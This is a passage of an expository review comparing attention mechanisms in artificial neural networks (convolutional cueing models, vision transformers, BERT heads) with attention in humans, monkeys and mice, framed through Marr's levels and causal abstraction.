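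*How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025), a commentary on the study, describes networks with three convolutional layers followed by two dense layers, in which every unit can draw on the whole image. The researchers showed the networks probe images and compared each unit's responses with and without a target or a cue box. Units in the early layers mostly responded to either the target or the box at a particular location. Units that responded to both were most common in the first dense layer. The cue's influence on responses to the target grew from layer to layer, much as attention has larger effects in later areas of a monkey's visual cortex.

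The cue changed the network's sensitivity to the target in four ways. The first resembles the ideal observer's calculation, which does not include the other three.

Some units compute a weighted sum of the evidence from both locations, with more weight on the cued one. The ideal observer does the same, with weights of 0.8 for the cued location and 0.2 for the other.

**Opponency.** Other units respond more to a target and cue at one location and less to a target and cue at the other. No part of the ideal observer does this, because more evidence at either location always raises its total. Subtraction can still be useful for detection. Suppose one unit computes left minus right, another computes right minus left, and neither can go below zero. If the evidence is 1 on both sides, both units stay at 0, but if a target raises one side to 3, the unit that favors that side responds with 2. The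 pair can therefore detect a target on either side, and a cue can make one unit more sensitive than the other.

Some units combine summation and opponency. They respond more to a target at either location, but a cue excites them at one location and inhibits them at the other.

**Interaction with the threshold.** CNN units commonly pass their input through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This can turn a cue that only adds to a unit's input into one that controls whether the target has any effect. Suppose a unit's input is −3 for an empty location, and a target and a cue box each add 2. The input is −1 with either one alone and 1 with both, so the ReLU outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The target therefore changes the output only if it is inside the box, even though the box adds the same amount to the input with or without a target.

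Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, find that the threshold effect occurs in the last convolutional layer and that the dense layer combines locations. That order makes sense because a small filter can cover both a target and the box around it, but comparing left with right requires a wider view.

The ReLU example also shows how a network could do worse on invalid trials without running out of any resource. A unit that responds only to a target in a box helps on the four-fifths of target trials where the target appears in a box, but it doesn't respond on the others. Chapman and Denison explain much of the cueing effect in this way. Targets usually came with boxes during training, so the network learned to detect the two together and saw fewer examples of a target without a box.

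At the algorithmic level, the network differs from both the ideal observer and gain models such as Reynolds and Heeger's, which need an outside source for the attention field. The CNN has no earlier step that selects a location to attend to. The box is one more feature in the image, and the same layers that detect the line also combine it with the box. Near-optimal use of a cue therefore doesn't require a separate selection step.

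"No attention mechanism" should be taken to mean only that the researchers built none in. Training produced units through which a cue changes the response to a target, and one could reasonably call those a mechanism of attention. If attention is the thing to be explained, as Wu argues again in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (2025), the network might attend, and the four mechanisms would explain how.

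### Looking for the same cells in mice

The CNNs contained kinds of unit that physiologists had not reported in studies of attention. To look for similar neurons in a brain, Srivastava and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the superior colliculus of mice doing a cueing task. Monkeys need this midbrain structure for attentive behaviour.

| Type of unit in the CNN | How it responds | Found in the mouse data? |
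|---|---|---|
| Cue-excitatory | More when a cue is present | Yes, and already well known |
| Cue-inhibitory | Less when a cue is present | Yes |
| Location-summation | More to targets and cues at either location | Yes |
| Location-opponent | More to a target and cue at one location, less at the other | Yes |
| Mixed summation and opponency | More to a target at either location, with opposite effects of the cue at the two locations | No |

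The data came from *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022), which reports recordings from 311 suitable neurons in four mice. A striped patch appeared on one side as a cue, then a second patch appeared on the other. On half the trials the cued patch tilted by 9 degrees, and the mouse had to lick a spout if it noticed. Unlike the CNN's cue, the mice's cue came first, so they had to remember it or keep track of which side was relevant in that block of trials. It was also always right, whereas the network's cue was right 80% of the time.

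Wang and colleagues had concluded that the cue mostly increased activity at the cued location and did little to suppress it elsewhere. In the last 200 milliseconds before a possible tilt, neurons fired an average of 4.22 spikes when the cue was on the side they represented, 4.05 when there was no cue, and 3.86 when it was on the other side. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Cue-inhibitory cells are compatible with this result, since average activity can rise while activity in a minority of cells falls. The CNN was useful as a guide because it gave researchers a reason to sort the cells before averaging them.

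The opponent cells are less surprising given the 2022 study, which found that a patch appearing on a neuron's own side usually made the neuron fire more, and that one appearing on the other side briefly made it fire less. Wang and colleagues suggested that the two halves of the colliculus might inhibit each other. The reanalysis adds that individual cells combine these opposite responses with the effects of the cue. The match would be more impressive if networks trained on unrelated tasks lacked such units, because any large population with varied responses to two places and two stimuli might contain some.

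Another result from the 2022 study may be better evidence that mice use the network's strategy. The cue raised a neuron's firing by about the same amount whether or not the patch then tilted, so single neurons became no better at telling a tilt from no tilt. The cue helped only when the two sides of the colliculus were compared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median neuron scored 0.63 with cues and 0.58 without at distinguishing a tilt on its own side from one on the other side. This fits weighing one location against another better than it fits seeing the cued location more clearly. But some of the improvement must come from the cue itself. Any tilt came on the cued side, so the extra firing the cue caused would have indicated the correct side even if the mouse had seen no tilt.

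The mixed cells are missing from the mouse data. UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types* suggests that brains may have biological constraints that the CNN lacks. It is also possible that such cells exist outside the colliculus, or that mice would develop them if their cue were sometimes wrong.

The two systems may share a way of representing the cue and target, which would be a similarity at the algorithmic level. It would not be a match at the implementational level, because a cell type here is defined by its pattern of responses, such as "more for left, less for right", and quite different wiring could produce the same pattern.

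### What people can do that the network can't

Chapman and Denison accept that learned combinations of cue and target might explain a good deal about highly trained animals. The mice in the 2022 study had practised for 20 to 30 days before researchers implanted the electrodes. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the cue's effect in the deeper layers of the colliculus grew as mice got better at the task, as we would expect if the mechanism were learned. Such learning might also explain why people get faster at finding things in familiar surroundings. But Chapman and Denison give two reasons to think that it can't explain human attention in general.

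People can direct their attention more flexibly than a feedforward CNN can. Someone waiting for a ride can learn the car's colour and immediately start looking for it, without training. People can also attend to a place without knowing what will appear there, or follow an instruction they heard some time ago. The CNN's response depends only on the current image and on connections that training has fixed. If the box became a sign that the target was probably on the *other* side, an experimenter could tell a person about the change but would have to retrain the network.

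The other reason is that in the response-cue experiments, an earlier cue still helps people even though a marker shows them exactly which location to judge. The ideal observer can't explain that result, and training a network for accuracy wouldn't lead it to use the earlier cue either, unless something in the network restricted how much it could process. Chapman and Denison conclude that the CNN's cueing effect comes largely from better decisions about whether a target is present, rather than from a change in how the network represents the image. Marr favoured this kind of evidence for telling algorithms apart.

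Experiments on the human brain also suggest that attention does more than weigh evidence at the end. In *Selective Visual Attention, Alive and Well!* (Carrasco, Eckstein and Nobre, 2025), a symposium that also covered Eckstein's CNNs, Carrasco describes briefly disrupting parts of the brain with magnetic pulses. Disrupting the earliest visual areas eliminated the effect of involuntary attention, the kind that a sudden flash attracts. Disrupting the human counterpart of the right frontal eye field greatly reduced the effect of voluntary attention. This region looks like a separate source of control, which the CNN doesn't have.

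*Disentangling inhibitory and excitatory effects of anticipatory spatial attention* describes recurrent networks in which a control layer, modelled on the prefrontal cortex, sends feedback to sensory layers. Before the stimulus arrived, this feedback went mainly to inhibitory units, especially those for the uncued location. The CNN can't prepare in this way, because it has nothing to process until the image arrives.

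Eckstein draws a stronger conclusion from the CNN studies than Chapman and Denison do. Fernandez (2024), in *AI learns to pay covert attention*, reports Eckstein's view that the behavioural effects come from an organism doing its best to find the target rather than from limits on the brain's resources. UC Irvine's announcement of the talk *Covert Attention B-sides and Horace Barlow's Neuron Doctrine* (2026) calls the limited-resource theory a "reigning dogma". But the CNN results can't rule out such a limit in people, and the response-cue experiments are a reason to think people have one.

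The lab's own summary, UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025), is more cautious. It objects to theories that assume an "attention homunculus", a module inside the brain that directs attention from place to place. But it leaves open whether this simple form of attention can explain everything people do, and asks what a specialized attention network and feedback might add. If a bee or a small CNN can benefit from a cue without either one, they are more likely to serve people in the flexible cases that Chapman and Denison describe.

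### Cues in words

In a follow-up study, *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*, Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026) partly tested flexibility by replacing the box with a spoken phrase, such as "attend left" or "monitor 3 o'clock", which was correct 80% of the time. People then looked for a tilted line at one of two locations. In the model, a language encoder turned the phrase into a list of numbers, a small network processed those numbers, and further layers combined the result with a CNN's output for the image.

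People's detection rate was 10.2 percentage points higher when the phrase was right than when it was wrong, and the model's was 9.8 points higher. Direct phrases such as "focus left" helped both more than negative or indirect ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock" did.

People and the model matched less closely in a version with four locations, where the difference was 34.7 points for 11 people and 22.3 points for ten copies of the model. Skaza and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but with so few people and models, a gap of 12 points is hard to dismiss. People seemed to rely on the cue as if it were right more than 90% of the time, while the models were closer to the ideal observer's strategy. If the three uncued locations are equally likely, an 80% cue makes the cued location 12 times as likely as any one of the others, and a 90% cue makes it 27 times as likely.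 People who trusted the cue too much would therefore miss more of the targets elsewhere.

The model could also use cues that were not in its training. This partly answers the objection about flexibility, since a new word can redirect the model at once. But the language encoder had learned from other text which words have similar meanings, and the model had already learned in detection training that words about places predict where targets will be. Following a new instruction about colour would be a harder test. The encoder, E5, is also a transformer, so the complete model does contain self-attention, but only among the words of the cue.

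The second objection still applies. This design combines the words with the image only after the convolutional layers have processed it, so the words can change how the model uses its visual features but not the features themselves. In monkeys, by contrast, stimulating the frontal eye field changes responses in V4, well before the visual system has finished processing the scene.

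## Comparing model attention with human gaze and brain activity

Cueing effects can appear without self-attention, so researchers have to look inside a transformer to find out whether its self-attention resembles human attention. They have compared attention weights, or the outputs of attention heads, with where people look, how fast people respond and how active their brains are.

### How the comparisons work

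A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. For any one token, an attention head assigns a weight to every patch, and these weights form a map of the image. Many ViTs also have a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole image, and researchers often use its weights as the map. They then record gaze or brain activity from people viewing the same images and calculate how well the map predicts the recordings.

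Gaze shows where the eyes point, so it misses covert attention. Reaction time measures how long a judgement takes, including the time to decide and press a button. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which lags behind neural activity by seconds and reflects many thousands of neurons at once. To compare a model with fMRI data, researchers usually fit a regression from the model's numbers to the activity at each point in the brain, then test it on data they left out.

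No model could predict gaze or brain data perfectly, because people differ and the same brain responds differently to repeats of the same image. Researchers therefore divide a model's score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score a model could get on the data. They may estimate this ceiling from how well one person's data predict another's, or one half of a group's data predict the other half's.

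A high score in a comparison with gaze or brain activity supports a match at only part of one of Marr's levels. If a model's attention map matches human gaze, the model and people favour the same places. This is evidence about what each system selects, which is part of the computational level, but not about why. If an attention head's outputs predict brain activity, the two share some information, which is evidence about representations at the algorithmic level. Neither result identifies the procedure either system uses, and neither is evidence that the model and the brain have matching parts.

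### Captioning models and human gaze

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks on the same data to write image captions. Each had an encoder that processed the image (a CNN or a ViT) and a decoder that wrote the words (a transformer or a recurrent LSTM). The LSTM decoders used the attention mechanism that Bahdanau and colleagues invented for translation.

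Forty-nine people viewed 200 photographs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Twenty-seven of them said what a person in the picture was paying attention to (the "social" task), and the other 22 described the whole scene (the "describe" task). The models did both tasks. The researchers averaged each model's attention weights over the words of its caption and correlated the resulting map with each person's gaze. For transformer decoders, which had 32 heads, they used the head that best matched gaze and checked that choice on held-out images.

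| | Gaze match, social task (% of human ceiling) | Gaze match, describe task (% of human ceiling) | Patches effectively attended, out of 196 | Similarity of maps between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 88.8 | 89.0 | about 195 | 0.75 |
| ViT + LSTM | 81.3 | 82.5 | about 195 | 0.77 |
| CNN + transformer | 73.8 | 60.3 | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| ViT + transformer | 56.6 | 46.8 | 121–148 | 0.35 |
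| People | 100 | 100 | 18 and 26 | 0.66 |

The LSTM decoders best matched where people looked, even though they spread their weights almost evenly over the image. The researchers measured the match with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the patches' weights. An even spread would give each patch 0.51% of the weight. A map that gives each face patch 0.52% and every other patch 0.50% has the same rank order as one that gives faces nearly all the weight. The transformer decoders were more selective, and their weights changed more between tasks than the LSTM decoders' weights or people's gaze did.

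The ceiling also makes the scores look better than they are. It is the average correlation between two people's gaze maps, which was 0.27 in the social task. If people's maps share a common pattern and otherwise differ by independent noise, a model that captured the pattern perfectly would have a correlation of √0.27, or 0.52, with each person's map. The best model's correlation was 0.24, which is 89% of the ceiling but less than half of 0.52.

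GBVS, a 2006 program that marks the parts of a picture that differ from the rest, matched gaze in the describe task about as well as the best captioning model. Christian and colleagues also caution that their transformer decoders were larger than their LSTM decoders, so size may explain some of the difference between them. People explore a picture to find what is worth describing, while the models process all 196 patches at once, so a diffuse attention map may score well partly because it covers those exploratory glances.

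These results concern attention from a decoder to an image. Like the attention in Bahdanau's translation system, this is closer to top-down attention than self-attention is. Testing self-attention requires attention maps from inside a vision transformer.

### Heads that look at faces

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, made that comparison using video. They trained 36 ViTs on the same 1.28 million photographs. Half learned to name the object in each photograph, and half were trained with DINO, a label-free method in which a "student" network sees small and large crops of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that sees only large ones.

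The researchers treated the peak of each head's map as the model's gaze position and compared it with the gaze of 104 people watching a 77-second video. For each kind of network, they used the five heads in each copy that came closest to human gaze. In the 12-layer DINO networks, these heads were about as close to typical human gaze as individual adults were. The networks trained with labels had the same architecture but were much further away, so self-attention alone isn't enough to produce human-like maps, and the training matters a great deal.

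The 144 DINO heads in the layers that matched people best fell into three groups: 24 focused on faces, 92 on whole bodies or objects, and 28 on the background. Only the face heads resembled human gaze, but their peaks were on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. In a clip of two boys talking, adults looked back and forth between them, while the face heads mostly stayed on one. The networks processed each frame separately, so they had no access to the movements that help people follow a conversation.

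A second set of 200 clips, watched by 63 adults, showed that the result depends on faces. The match held for films with human actors but was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films. Three networks that other researchers had trained on human gaze data matched people in all three genres, and at least two of them were convolutional. Networks can therefore predict gaze without self-attention, so a match with gaze is weak evidence that people use anything like self-attention.

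### Grouping or selecting

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that the name "attention" is a mistake. In their account, the product of a query and a key measures how similar two patches are. Each patch then takes in information from the patches most like it, so similar patches become more similar. Psychologists call this grouping by similarity, and it explains why people see alternating rows of red and green dots as rows. They add that a ViT has no feedback, so a goal can't affect what it favours, and any attention it has must be bottom-up.

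Their first experiment used 1,800 images of shapes in rows, with two alternating kinds that differed in one feature, such as colour or size. For each channel of a self-attention layer's output, they calculated

grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the average outputs for the two kinds of shape. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2. The standard ViT averaged above 0.2 in every layer and for every feature. But this is weak evidence that self-attention does the grouping, because a channel that simply responds to red would also have a high index for red and green shapes, even if no patch took in anything from another.

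Their second experiment tested bottom-up selection. In each of 2,514 artificial images, one item in a grid differed from the rest in colour, orientation or size, so it "pops out" to people. The researchers averaged the output of each self-attention layer into a map and checked how soon the map's peaks led to the odd item. In most models, the last layer's map did no better than chance. In 2,001 photographs, each with one odd object, nearly every layer gave that object less prominence than the objects around it.

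Later work supports the grouping claim for early layers. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) used the same photographs to examine 16 ViTs, but measured the attention weights instead of the output. They picked one patch on the odd object and one on another object, then added up the weight each gave to objects of its own kind, to other objects and to the background. In most models, early layers mainly favoured objects of the same kind, as Mehrani and Tsotsos would expect. Deeper layers gave more weight to the background and to different objects.

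The matrices that produce queries and keys explain how this can happen. If two patches have vectors x and y, and W<sub>q</sub> and W<sub>k</sub> are the query and key matrices, then the score before scaling is

x<sup>T</sup> (W<sub>q</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>k</sub>) y.

This measures similarity only if the combined matrix in the brackets pairs each feature with itself. It could instead pair "fish" with "water", so that a patch showing a fish gives a large weight to the water around it. Pan and colleagues split the matrix into pairs of features and measured how similar the two features in each pair were. The similarity was high in early layers and fell in deeper ones, to about zero in the middle layers of some models. In DINO and several other models, it rose again near the final layer. So self-attention can both group similar patches and gather context, and the balance depends on the layer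 and the training.

The pop-out result has held up less well. Yamamoto and colleagues showed their DINO networks five artificial displays, each with one odd region. The face heads picked out odd colours, sizes, shapes and orientations as well as GBVS did, and also found a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching, which GBVS missed. Yamamoto and colleagues used far fewer displays than Mehrani and Tsotsos, and they measured the class token's weights in chosen groups of heads rather than the output of whole layers. But their finding shows that some heads can select an unusual item, even if the average over a layer does not.

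Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the class token provides top-down attention, because it sends a query to every patch and receives information back. This doesn't answer the objection about goals, because the query depends only on the image and on training, like the CNN's response to a cue, so it can't reflect a new goal.

### How attention spreads over an object

If self-attention groups patches, it may correspond better to the way people group parts of a scene into objects. In *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023), 42 people kept their eyes on a dot in the middle of a photograph and judged whether a second dot was on the same object. They answered faster when it was, and fastest when it was also close to the first dot. One explanation is that attention spreads from the first dot through the object and reaches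 nearby parts first.

The researchers simulated this with a DINO network:

1. Start with the patch under the central dot.
2. Add connected patches whose keys are similar enough to those of the patches already in the region.
3. Lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Count the steps until the region reaches the second dot, and use the count to predict reaction time.

The simulation took more steps to reach far dots than close ones, in line with the human averages. But it compared keys with keys, whereas self-attention compares queries with keys. The researchers also added the step-by-step spreading, and a transformer does nothing like it when processing an image. The result is therefore about representation, and shows that DINO's keys contain information about objects that a spreading process could use.

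A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), predicted reaction times on individual trials. Seventy-two students judged pairs of dots in 1,020 combinations of image and position, and were right 90% of the time. For each of nine networks, the researchers trained a small extra network to predict the students' average reaction time from the final vectors for the two patches under the dots, and tested it on trials left out of its training.

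DINOv3, the newest transformer in the set, predicted reaction times best. A similar readout trained to do the task itself was right on 91.9% of trials with DINOv3, against 70.6% and 72.2% with two transformers of the same size that had been trained with labels. Across the nine networks, how well a network's vectors separated one object from another had a correlation of 0.95 with how well it predicted people's reaction times.

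One convolutional network, trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer, also did well, scoring 86.7%, while convolutional networks trained with labels scored 60.0% and 67.4%. Self-attention may make it easier to learn which patches belong together, but a network without it can learn much the same representation.

### Attention heads and brain activity

For language, the closest comparison with the brain uses the vectors that attention heads produce rather than their attention weights. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) analysed fMRI recordings from 63 people listening to stories. They gave the same stories to BERT, an early language model, and used the outputs of all 144 of its heads (12 in each of 12 layers) to predict activity in the brain's language areas. They used the correlation between listeners'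 responses as a noise ceiling.

The head outputs predicted brain activity better than grammatical labels did in most language areas. They did about as well as BERT's full word vectors, which accumulate the results of every layer. Good prediction therefore doesn't show that attention is the part of the model that resembles the brain. A head's output also contains the content it has moved, so it could predict activity because the brain represents the same content, even if the brain selects that content differently.

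To separate the two, the researchers reduced each output to its overall size, which removes most of the content. These sizes still predicted activity in the temporal lobe better than fixed word meanings did, but the fixed meanings did better in the angular gyrus, a higher-level language area.

Kumar and colleagues then examined how much each head contributed to predicting activity in different brain areas. Heads that drew on words from further back in the story contributed more in prefrontal areas and the front of the left temporal lobe. Two patterns of head contributions accounted for 92% of the variation between areas. When the researchers shuffled the output features among the heads of each layer, the first two patterns accounted for only 17%, so the division into heads matters to the result. GPT-2, which draws only on earlier words, showed similar trends. Perhaps the simplest explanation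 is that brain areas and heads both differ in how much context they use. That would be a real similarity, but recurrent networks could share it.

In vision, Christian and colleagues used maps of their captioning models' attention weights to predict fMRI responses from eight people who had seen about 1,000 images. Of the four regions they tested, the fit was worst in the parietal cortex, which helps set priorities among locations and where they had expected the best fit. The maps did better in early visual cortex and two regions further along the visual pathways. The choice of encoder affected the fit and the choice of decoder had no overall effect, the opposite of the gaze results.

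The people in the scanner kept their eyes still and judged whether they had seen each picture before, so they had no reason to attend to the parts that matter for a caption. The maps probably predicted their brain activity because a map also contains information about where things are in the image, which visual cortex would represent regardless of what the person was attending to.

### What attention weights leave out

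All comparisons that use attention weights assume that the model relies on the inputs with large weights. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Working mainly with recurrent networks that classified text, they reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction.

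The "Mary said she" example shows how this can happen. The weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gave an output of (7.1, 2.9). Weights of 0.42, 0 and 0.58 give the same output, because the value for "she" is exactly halfway between the other two. The first set suggests that the head relies on "Mary", and the second that it relies mostly on "she", but the rest of the network receives the same input either way.

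Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model must compute its weights for every text by one rule. The fact that other weights would have worked doesn't show that the actual ones had no effect. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only possible one or just a plausible one.

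Both sides have a point, but a map of attention weights still doesn't fully show what a transformer uses. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. In deeper layers, the token for a patch already contains information from other patches, so a weight on a patch of sky may bring in information about a bird. Maps can also contain artifacts, and *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found them in the average maps of three widely used models, including DINOv2. These artifacts come from tokens with unusually long vectors, and giving the model a few spare tokens can remove them.

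Christian and colleagues cite work by Langlois and others in which gradients predicted what people select better than attention weights did. A gradient measures how much a small change to each part of the image would change the model's answer, so it is closer than an attention weight to what the model relies on.

Recent papers examine why an attention head assigns the weights it does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) states that "we lack tools" for this, and splits the match between queries and keys into interpretable components. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the part of a match that depends on the positions of two image patches from the part that depends on their content. These methods explain where the weights come from, but finding out what the weights do requires changing them and observing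 the effect.

One engineering study comes close to such a test. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) used maps to choose which parts of an image a classifier would see. DINO's maps guided the classifier better overall than maps from UNISAL, a model trained on human gaze, although DINO's maps used more of the image. DINO's weights therefore mark useful parts of an image, but the parts most useful to a classifier need not be the ones people look at.

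### Whether better AI is a better model of the brain

Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argue in a 2026 article that better AI does not mean better models of biology. Some evidence from research on attention supports them. Christian and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fel and others, including Linsley and Serre, which found that as image classifiers became more accurate, the parts of an image that influenced them became less like the parts that people rely on. Size didn't help much in Christian and colleagues' own comparison either. Their best model, with about 63 million parameters, matched human gaze about as well as two models with 7 and 9 billion.

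The dot experiment is the strongest evidence here for the opposite view. Three generations of DINO transformers scored 76.5%, 89.0% and 91.9% at grouping, and Adeli and colleagues report that the models' predictions of reaction times also improved steadily across generations. They also cite work by Lonnqvist and others in which larger models trained on more data came closer to people at joining fragments into contours.

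These findings are compatible if a network's match with people depends on the task it is improving at. Fel and colleagues studied networks that were improving at naming objects, which a network can do from texture or background without finding the object's edges. A network that improves at judging whether two dots lie on the same object has to represent the object's edges, which people also need for that task.

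The training results fit this explanation. Adding a much larger set of labelled photographs raised a transformer's grouping score only from 70.6% to 72.2%. Without the larger set, DINO training gave a score of 76.5%, and training a transformer to fill in hidden parts of images gave 80.7%.

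## When one description fits two systems

Some artificial networks favour the places where people look, and the vectors inside others predict people's reaction times. A correspondence requires more than such a resemblance, because it claims that one description is true of both systems. Sawant and Singh (2020), in *Understanding Attention*, proposed a description of attention in general by putting brains and computers in a single scheme based on Marr's levels:

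| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Computational | Finding the most salient inputs efficiently; using limited computational resources well by means of a bottleneck |
| Algorithmic | Differentiable programming; object-oriented deep learning; memory-augmented networks; probabilistic graphical models |
| Implementational (brain) | Spike codes and population codes in neural circuits; reinforcement learning and neuromodulatory systems |
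| Implementational (computer) | Ordinary processors and graphics processors; chips that imitate spiking neurons |

Brains and computers have separate entries only at the implementational level, which implies that they share everything above it. But the algorithmic entries are tools for building models, and naming a tool doesn't explain how a system works, just as naming a programming language wouldn't explain how Marr's cash register adds. Differentiable programming, for example, means writing software that gradient-based learning can adjust. An engineer could use it to write self-attention, the normalization model or a weather forecasting model. The algorithmic entries don't specify what a system compares or what it does with the result.

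That leaves the computational level, where the two systems might share two goals. The first, picking out the most important inputs, is too general, because an email spam filter does it too. The second, using limited resources well, is more specific, but it is doubtful that this goal applies to artificial attention, because a standard attention head makes its selection too late to save much work. Sawant and Singh offer the scheme as one possible analysis and accept that other frameworks might suit the comparison better. To improve the scheme, researchers would first have to decide what counts as the algorithm of a trained network.

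### Three meanings of "algorithm"

The word "algorithm" can refer to the procedure that trains a network, the equations the network applies to its input, or the procedure its trained weights carry out.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, use the first meaning when they analyse DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. Its goal is to choose actions that earn a high score. They call its learning method, Q-learning, the algorithm, and place the architecture of its neural network at the implementational level. But when they analyse only the convolutional network that processes DQN's images, they treat that network's architecture as the algorithm and the processors it runs on as the implementation. They find this flexibility useful because an analyst can study either a whole system or one of its parts. In a comparison with a brain, the same convolution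 can therefore belong to the algorithmic or the implementational level, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

The forward pass is the set of equations that turn a network's input into its output. In an attention head, these equations compute scores, apply a softmax to them and use the results to mix the values. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, consider it trivial to call the forward pass the algorithm, because that leaves out what the network has learned to do with those equations. A transformer applies the same equations before training, when it can't yet do anything useful.

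Nobody writes down the learned procedure, so researchers have to discover it. Davies and Khakzar give the example of an induction circuit processing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and the circuit uses the earlier "Durs" to predict "ley" next. To test this explanation, a researcher could copy the circuit's activity into the model while it processes "Thus, the argument must be val". If the explanation is right, the model should continue with "ley" instead of "id".

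Whether two systems share an algorithm depends on which meaning applies:

| Systems compared | Same training procedure? | Same forward pass? | Same learned procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An induction head and a head that averages its inputs, in one transformer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two vision transformers of the same design, one trained with labels and one with DINO | No | Yes | Only partly |
| A transformer and an LSTM, both trained to predict the next token | Yes | No | Possibly |

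A comparison between a transformer and a brain also depends on what counts as the algorithm. If it is the training procedure, the comparison is about whether brains learn by something like gradient descent. That has little to do with attention, since networks without self-attention learn that way too. If it is the forward pass, every softmax head resembles the normalization model of visual cortex in one respect, because both divide by a pooled total. If it is the learned procedure, the comparison differs between heads. An induction head is worth comparing with human recall, but a head that averages all its inputs does not select among them by content. A convolutional network could also match the brain in its learned procedure, because it can learn to give more weight to evidence from a cued location.

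Researchers also disagree about which of Marr's levels circuits belong to. Davies and Khakzar treat discovering circuits as a way to find algorithms, while Ku and colleagues put circuits at the implementational level. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply Marr's levels to brains and networks together, also ask about the role of attention heads at the implementational level. Two papers could therefore report the same match between an attention head and a neural circuit but assign it to different levels.

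### Descriptions that fit too much

A description can be true of two systems because it is true of nearly everything. For example, "retrieves values by matching keys" applies to any linear layer trained in the standard way, because such a layer is equivalent to a key–value memory. If a description would still be true after an engineer removed the model's attention layers, it doesn't describe attention, though it may describe something real.

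The choice of units can also produce or hide a match. An attention head corresponds to a whole cortical area in one proposed circuit and to a group of neurons within a column in another, so the same recordings could support one proposal and count against the other. In vision transformers, averages over a whole layer mostly failed to pick out the odd item in a display, but some individual heads succeeded. Davies and Khakzar warn that an analysis of attention heads alone will miss anything the per-token networks do. Such an analysis would also have missed the normalization outside attention that strengthened a belief when two clues agreed in Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers.

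Using the smallest units doesn't solve the problem. He and colleagues point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces behaviour. A better approach is to test whether the units matter. When Kumar and colleagues shuffled features among the heads in each layer of BERT, most of the pattern that linked heads to brain areas disappeared, which is evidence that heads were a meaningful unit for that comparison.

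### The triviality argument

Even a precise description can fit too easily if the rule that connects it to the physical system is loose. Early accounts of computation held that a physical system carries out a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that they occur in the same order. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A and C, and a cup of coffee cools from 80 degrees to 79, 78 and then 77. If 80 and 78 stand for A, 79 for B and 77 for C, the coffee counts as carrying out the program. This method works for any program and for any system that never returns to an earlier state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that such "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that the criteria had to be stricter.

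The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the system must have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations between them. The mapping must then cover what would happen in other circumstances as well as what did happen. The coffee fails this test because no part of it corresponds to the program's input, and a different input might send the program from A to C. If someone warmed the coffee from 79 degrees back to 80, the mapping would put it in state A again, but it would then cool through 79 whatever the program was supposed to do next.

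Comparisons of models with brains face a milder version of this problem. Researchers use regressions to map models to brain activity, and they choose the mappings because they fit. Most are linear, because if a weighted sum can extract some information, later neurons could probably extract it too. Geiger and colleagues note that some neuroscientists consider linear mappings too permissive, while others think they may be too restrictive.

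### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make Chalmers's reply precise with the theory of causal abstraction. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a complicated system if interventions have the same effects in both. To check this, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Assign each variable in the simple model to a separate group of parts in the system, with a rule for reading the variable's value from those parts.
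2. Change a variable in the model.
3. Make the corresponding change to the parts of the system.
4. Let both run, translate the system's final state into the model's terms, and see whether the results agree.

They must agree for every change that the mapping covers.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within each pair, "same" or "different", is alike for both. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that checks whether the two variables agree.

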